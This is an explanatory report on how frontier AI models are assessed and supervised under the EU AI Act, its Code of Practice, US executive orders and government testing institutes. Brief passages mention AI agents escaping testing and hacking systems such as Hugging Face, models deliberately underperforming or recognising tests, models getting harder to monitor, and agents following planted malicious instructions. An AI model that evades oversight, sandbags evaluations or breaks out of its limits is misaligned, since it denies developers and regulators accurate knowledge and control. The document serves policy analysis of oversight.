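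In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. During those years, TÜV never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. Purchase records would have shown how little medical gel PIP was buying. The court nevertheless held that notified bodies had no general duty under EU law at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records. They had to investigate fully only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

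TÜV maintained that it was a victim of the fraud. PIP did deceive it, and the head of PIP went to prison, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. A notified body that questions its clients closely risks losing them to a more lenient competitor, though the PIP case doesn't prove that payment made TÜV lenient. The AI Act keeps this incentive to be lenient, since the maker normally chooses and pays its notified body.

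Defenders of having makers pay for assessments point out that this spares taxpayers the cost and that a notified body with a reputation for laxity can lose its designation. The Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess and forbids them from selling those companies consulting services. These rules address some conflicts of interest, but companies still pay the bodies that assess them. Researchers have tested other ways of paying auditors in other industries.

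After the scandal, the EU's 2017 medical device law required notified bodies to carry out a surprise audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and allows additional tests during them, but doesn't expressly require surprise visits. Makers of AI systems could also mislead an assessor by submitting a different version of the model from the one their customers use, without having to hide any physical materials.

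The Omnibus makes one exception to the maker's free choice of assessor. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. The Commission would then be both assessor and enforcer for some of the largest AI companies. These companies would have less opportunity to choose a lenient assessor, but the result would depend on how many technical staff the Commission can hire.

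## European Union rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find and keep the European Commission informed. If the Commission is dissatisfied, it can test a model itself and demand changes or a withdrawal. Although the Lyon firm must finish a conformity assessment before it can sell its CV-screening tool, the company that built the underlying language model can release it without anyone's approval and needs no certificate, notified body or CE mark.

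The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities can only ask the Commission to act against a model's developer.

### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Under Articles 53 and 54, the developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Neither article requires developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

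The duty to test starts at a hundred times that amount of computation. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. For example, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens. A company planning to train such a model must therefore notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test.

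Because computation is only a proxy for danger, Article 52 allows exceptions for models above and below the threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing notes, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the size of its training data and its number of users. This could cover a capable distilled model. But a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which must first learn of the model some other way.

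Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Few companies would use that much computation for fine-tuning, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less.

### What Article 55 requires

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt a developer from any of these duties.

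According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must include adversarial testing (red-teaming), and the developer must document the results. The article doesn't name a protocol, set a pass mark or require an outside evaluator.

This is mainly a duty to test, but a developer that finds a serious danger and does nothing violates the separate duty to reduce risk. The developer chooses the remedy, at least until the Commission objects.

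Harmonised standards could eventually supply the missing detail, and following one would give developers a presumption of conformity. For now, most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show how they comply.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code after consulting more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and other interested parties. Companies therefore had less control over the Code than over the safety frameworks they write themselves. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is limited to models with systemic risk.

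The Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but it signed the Code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the European market.

For each risk, a signatory goes through roughly the following procedure:

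1. **It defines risk tiers.** The company describes measurable levels of danger, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
2. **It evaluates the model.** Suitable methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help.
3. **It decides whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with its tiers and leaves a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
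4. **It acts on the decision.** It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.
5. **It reports to the AI Office.** The office normally receives a detailed Model Report by the time the company releases the model, but doesn't have to approve it.

As in California, each company decides how much danger is acceptable, so one signatory could release a model that another would hold back, and neither would break the Code. But the AI Office sees the reasoning behind each tier and can challenge a tier it considers too lax. The public and California's attorney general may not see that reasoning.

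The Code is much stricter about test conditions. Evaluators must use state-of-the-art elicitation and try to detect whether a model is deliberately underperforming. For misuse risks, they must match the tools and effort of a realistic attacker. A one-day hacking test with a crude harness would probably satisfy a vague framework in California, but it would be hard to defend under the Code. But the Code doesn't set a minimum number of days or a budget, so a company and the AI Office could still disagree about how much elicitation is enough.

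### When an outsider must test the model

The Code requires independent external evaluation in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions.

A company can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model whose risks are acceptable. This avoids repeating an expensive evaluation for every minor release. But the company makes the comparison itself, partly from its own tests. If those tests miss a new ability, the company will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need external evaluation.

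A company can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while few organisations can do these evaluations, though it gives a company little reason to help create more.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' test data without permission or take legal action against evaluators who work in good faith. Under a private contract, an evaluator would have to negotiate for each of these protections.

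### Who signed and what they gained

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral as signatories of the Code, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds Microsoft. In July 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

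According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission promises signatories of the Code "increased trust" and will concentrate on checking whether they follow it. Signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, but under Article 101 the Commission must consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The main practical benefit of signing is probably that a company knows what the AI Office will ask about.

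A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs. Under *Article 55*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Christoph notes that non-signatories can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

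The Code is voluntary, but the Commission now compares every provider against it, which weakens Meta's position. Meta can reject the Code's requirement for outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention, but it will have to explain why its own testing is good enough without them.

### From a request for information to a withdrawal

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

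| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | When necessary; to request safeguards, it first needs an evaluation that raises serious concern |
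| 101 | Fine the developer | After an intentional or negligent breach |

An evaluation under Article 92 can involve more access to the model than most private ones. The Commission's implementing regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026. It lets the Commission request the model's source code, weights (its learned parameters) and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the company gives its employees. By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic cannot see the model's architecture.

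The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would trace the evaluators' work. This makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests the Commission uses and train its next model to pass them, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising a test.

Article 93 allows the Commission to settle a case without a fine. A developer can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer remedies to end an investigation. Such commitments could produce safeguards quickly, though the public might never learn whether the developer had broken the law.

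The Commission can impose safeguards against a company's wishes only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, so its power to require them depends on how well it can test models.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens proceedings. To do so, the Commission must show an urgent risk of serious harm and make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the rules. This is as close as the regime comes to blocking a release, but it doesn't require the developer to prove in advance that its model is safe.

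The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the Future of Life Institute's account of Article 101 gives a single maximum for all violations. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine.

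### What the Scientific Panel can start

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, helps the Commission identify dangers and advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. The Commission appointed the experts in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh leads the panel, according to the European Commission.

The Panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. A majority of the 60 members must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that a third of the members can authorise a request for information. The Panel cannot compel a company to act, but it can make the AI Office take a decision it might otherwise postpone.

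The Commission may also appoint members as evaluators without an open call. It must first consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer being evaluated, or with another developer, in the previous 12 months. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, founded Apollo Research, which signed its agreement with OpenAI in November. That contract would count against Apollo as an evaluator of OpenAI, and perhaps of a rival. The rule is sensible, but each private contract a leading evaluator signs leaves the Commission with fewer independent experts to choose from.

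Companies that build on a model can also start a case. If the Lyon firm's supplier withheld the required documentation, the firm could complain through a channel the Commission opened on 31 July (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A separate tool lets people who work with developers report violations securely. California's law protects only employees whose jobs involve critical risks, but the Commission describes no such limit on who can use its tool.

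### Models released before August 2025

Developers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This extension does not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025.

The extension therefore has little effect on today's most capable models. It matters more for older models that companies still sell or have published openly, because a developer can't recall every copy of an open model. The guidelines don't require developers to retrain these models if that is impossible, or to recover training information if doing so would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must, however, disclose and justify what is missing.

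The rules for older general-purpose models are stricter than those for older high-risk systems. Developers of older general-purpose models must comply by a fixed deadline even if they never change the model, while makers of high-risk systems can keep selling an older design until they change it significantly.

### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. His firm represents developers in the EU, so he was well placed to know the exact date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).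 A spokesman confirmed the requests the same day, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

Reports also differ on whether companies had to answer. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", and the Commission's spokesman also called them "simple". Under the separate procedure for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request. Article 91, which governs models, does not distinguish simple requests from others, and its official text states that the developer "shall supply the information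 requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*).

The requests were therefore binding despite their title. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that requests for information would become mandatory in August. But a company that ignored one would probably not be fined immediately, because the Commission can send a second request first, according to Euractiv.

The Commission contacted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said that it sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

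The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how to conduct external evaluations, including how much time they need. The guidance may be more important than the questions, because the Code leaves companies to decide what access and time are adequate, and a company that ignores the guidance will find it harder to claim that it did not know what the Commission expected.

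By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48. It has not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave useful answers.

### The autumn questions about incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

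In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These are good questions for a regulator to ask, but the attack on Hugging Face was already about four months old when the Commission asked how many incidents there had been.

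The companies might argue that they did not have to answer questions about models still in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* says the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad interpretation will lead to legal disputes.

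The official's position makes practical sense, since an escaped model can do as much damage as one on sale. Its legal basis is less secure. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a model that breaks out of a test has not obviously been supplied to anyone. The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That argument is stronger for a model the company also sells in Europe than for one it has never released.

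### Staff and testing capacity

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The unit has about four people for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions, while METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone.

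The Commission is trying to add capacity from outside. In August it announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing. It has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including evaluating AI agents. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' claims.

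Those environments will need strong security. If the Commission ever copies a frontier model's weights into one, someone could steal them from there as well as from the developer. The Commission could reduce this risk by testing on the developer's own infrastructure, but it would then have to trust the developer to provide the right version of the model.

### Too slow or too demanding

Critics who want faster enforcement say the Commission is not making full use of its powers. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy groups, wrote an open letter to EU leaders, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that the groups want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the EU must be able to verify what developers report about their computing and test results, since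 the strictest duties depend on those reports.

The second demand seems more urgent. If the Commission based fines on companies' own figures, it would mostly punish those that reported honestly. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has now.

Slow enforcement at this stage doesn't necessarily mean failure. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the early requests still made platforms take the law more seriously. But AI models change faster than platforms. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra ten days after the Commission sent its first requests under the AI Act, which did not require the company to wait until the Commission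 had read the answers.

Other critics consider the duties too heavy. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act by two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. Google signed the Code but warned that it could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter but called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation.

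The complaint about cost is weak for the largest developers, which already run most of these tests under their own frameworks. It is stronger for a smaller company whose model took barely more than 10²⁵ operations to train. That company must assess the same four risks as OpenAI, even though its model may be well behind the frontier and add little danger. The exception for models that are similarly safe or safer reduces this work somewhat. The Commission can also raise the threshold without new legislation, which would leave its small safety unit with fewer models to supervise.

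## Government testing based on executive orders and agreements

A statute lets the European Commission demand a frontier model's weights. No American statute gives the federal government that power, so a president who wants to test models without new legislation has to use an existing law that applies or ask developers to cooperate. President Biden did both. President Trump's order of June 2026 formally relies on cooperation.

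### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct the National Security Agency to build a benchmark or the Commerce Department to open a testing centre, if Congress has already provided money they can use. It doesn't by itself bind a private company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor an act of Congress gave him that power.

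A president needs a statute to bind a company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, and collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration used that law to require licences for exporting the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover releases to American customers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

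The government can also enforce consumer protection law against AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several of them. The law firm expects the commission to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. Consumer protection law lets the commission punish a company for misleading its customers about a test, but it doesn't give the commission a general power to decide which tests a model must pass.

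As a large customer, the government can also set conditions on what it buys. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for weapons development and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its government version of Claude without restrictions. In March 2026 he instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

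Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation made under the other statute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law in the second case covers technology whose function someone may "manipulate". The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the company's intentions are noble. The ruling lets the government treat a model's built-in refusals as a reason to exclude it from government purchasing, but it doesn't let the Pentagon stop Anthropic from selling Claude to other customers.

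These powers don't create a general licensing requirement for AI models. No federal statute makes it unlawful to release a model without permission, and a president can't create that offence by executive order. The government can still pressure companies without a licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, mentions the administration's "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model" with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance with the new voluntary scheme.

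### Orders 14110 and 14409 compared

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a very large model. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

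A company had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process and the model's weights from attackers, and the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST finished its guidelines for such tests, the order required the company to include its results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Critics had argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to address shortages of military supplies rather than to supervise software, but no court had ruled on that argument before the revocation.

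The Trump administration changed course in 2026 after models appeared that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the change. The president called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, but he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
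|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for companies' part | Defense Production Act | Companies' consent |
| Models covered | Above a published compute threshold | Above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| When it applies | From the planning of a training run | Before release to trusted partners |
| What the government gets | Reports, including red-team results | Access to the model |
| Dangers it names for testing | Biology, cyber, influence, self-replication | Cyber |
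| Who writes the test method | NIST, in guidelines | Treasury, NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| Who runs the tests | Company | Government |
| If a company refuses | Penalties under the Act | Nothing |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and section 3(c) rules out a licence |

Order 14110 required companies to give officials documents but not access to their models. If a company reported a reassuring score from a crude test harness, officials could not use the order to test the model themselves. Order 14409 lets officials run their own tests, which might find what the company missed, but only if the company agrees. Combining the two by making access to the model compulsory would go further than either order.

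The Congressional Research Service sees the 2026 order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

The new order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, according to Section 5 of the text in the Federal Register. A developer whose trade secrets leaked during a government test would therefore have to sue under some other law or a contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to closely examine the confidentiality terms before they take part.

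### How a review under Order 14409 works

The order describes a sequence in which the government and the developer each control some steps.

1. **The developer approaches the government.** It can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Nothing in the order obliges it to ask.
2. **The director of the NSA decides.** He consults three other officials by title, including the national cyber director in the White House, and others from the Pentagon as appropriate, but the decision is his.
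3. **The developer gives the government access.** This lasts for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. **The developer and the government choose those partners.** They might be banks or electricity companies that want to find the flaws in their own software before attackers do.
5. **The developer decides whether to release the model to everyone else.** The order gives the government no vote on this.

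The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a company plans to give a model to several banks on 1 April, the government's access could begin as early as 2 March. The order sets no interval between the partner release and the public one, so the public release might follow a week or several months later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be within the order's terms, although three days may be too short for a serious hacking test.

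These steps make more sense as a head start for defenders than as a safety approval. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If a new model can break into hospital software, hospitals benefit from knowing before anyone else gets the model, whether or not officials consider it too dangerous to sell. The same approach would work badly for a model that helps people design pathogens, because a population can't be protected against a new pathogen in a month.

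*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the NSA director's role because he both helps to set the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first and that security agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money and already have secure facilities. The proposal would add time and some cost. Several of the centres work closely with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would check, than of AI developers.

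Secret criteria also make it harder for developers to plan. Ropes & Gray point out that a company may not know whether its model will meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it normally could on a federal standard. They expect foreign developers to hesitate before handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the EU, by contrast, publishes its criteria for classifying AI.

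### The framework nobody has published

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the terms on which companies take part. Two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework.

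Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all subject to the framework, saw a draft and sent joint comments. The companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. An A/B test compares two versions of a product, usually by giving them to different groups of users. If the exemption covers tests on the public, some people could use a version of a model before the government has examined it.

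The same report indicates that the framework covers only proprietary models. That would exclude models whose weights anyone can download, even though developers can't withdraw downloaded copies if a later test reveals a danger.

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman said so. He called the process "productive", but the public can't tell from that how long the government had the model or whether it found anything.

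Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson's response to such demands: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them". The two sides reached an agreement about the records in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key ones.

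The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

- **The framework itself.** It is seven pages long, carries the date 31 July and bears the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- **A draft executive order from 24 May.** The government cites this as the record that covers the legal authority for the scheme.
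- **28 messages to AI companies.** They identify trusted partners that may use a covered model before its release.

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The government also says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that a company proposes customers and the White House approves them, which would give officials influence over who gets an early commercial advantage.

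In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy's page on the case, Allen (2026) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The text of the order doesn't support this, because a developer can legally release a model without asking anyone. Allen also goes too far in saying that the process has no legal authority of any kind, since the government doesn't normally need a special statute to accept an invitation to test something. The objection would be much stronger if it turned out that officials had threatened companies that declined to take part.

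The government argues that disclosure would gravely damage national security and that it can't release even part of any record. The argument is plausible for the benchmark tasks, which attackers could study and developers could train on. Naming trusted partners might also expose them to hackers. The need to keep every sentence about confidentiality, access and the companies' obligations secret is less clear. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims, and the text remained unpublished.

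### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The NSA decides which models count as covered, but the Commerce Department has much of the government's experience in testing them. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there in 2023, as part of NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

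In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration asked the centre to lead assessments related to national security.

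In September 2025 the centre also published its finding that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so the centre could test it without an agreement.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST said testing could take place in classified facilities, with evaluators from across the government. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had also begun work with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for evaluating a system without exposing confidential data. Such methods could eventually make companies less worried about handing over a model.

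Despite these partners, the centre's position was insecure. No statute establishes it, so the administration can reorganise it at will. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up equity in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

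The June halt in publication was to last while agencies implemented Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times. The officials behind the halt, who included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told the centre to take down the announcement of its May agreements. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The framework was finished in August, which should have weakened the original reason for the halt, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had not resumed publishing its research.

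In October, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), it did issue guidance with the NSA and CISA. The ten voluntary practices deal with AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing, as OpenAI's did in July. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several, such as restricting agents to an approved list of network addresses and checking that monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting an agent. The agencies ask companies to report such incidents to CAISSI and the NSA, but a company's senior leaders still decide whether the risk is low enough to resume a run.

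In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. The Associated Press later described the arrangement as a request to report informally.

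Some critics fear that officials will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, so it needs a powerful backer, but an administration that wants America to lead in AI has an interest in what the centre reports. If the centre published its findings regularly, outsiders could see whether that interest affects the results.

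### A British institute that publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute has a legal status similar to CAISSI's. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of a government department, tests models by agreement with their developers, and can't compel a company to hand over a model or change it. It doesn't certify models as safe. Its budget is much larger than CAISSI's, and it regularly publishes evaluations of named models.

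One of these appeared in April 2026 and covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The institute placed the model in a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from exploring the network to fully controlling it, and an early mistake can block later steps. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

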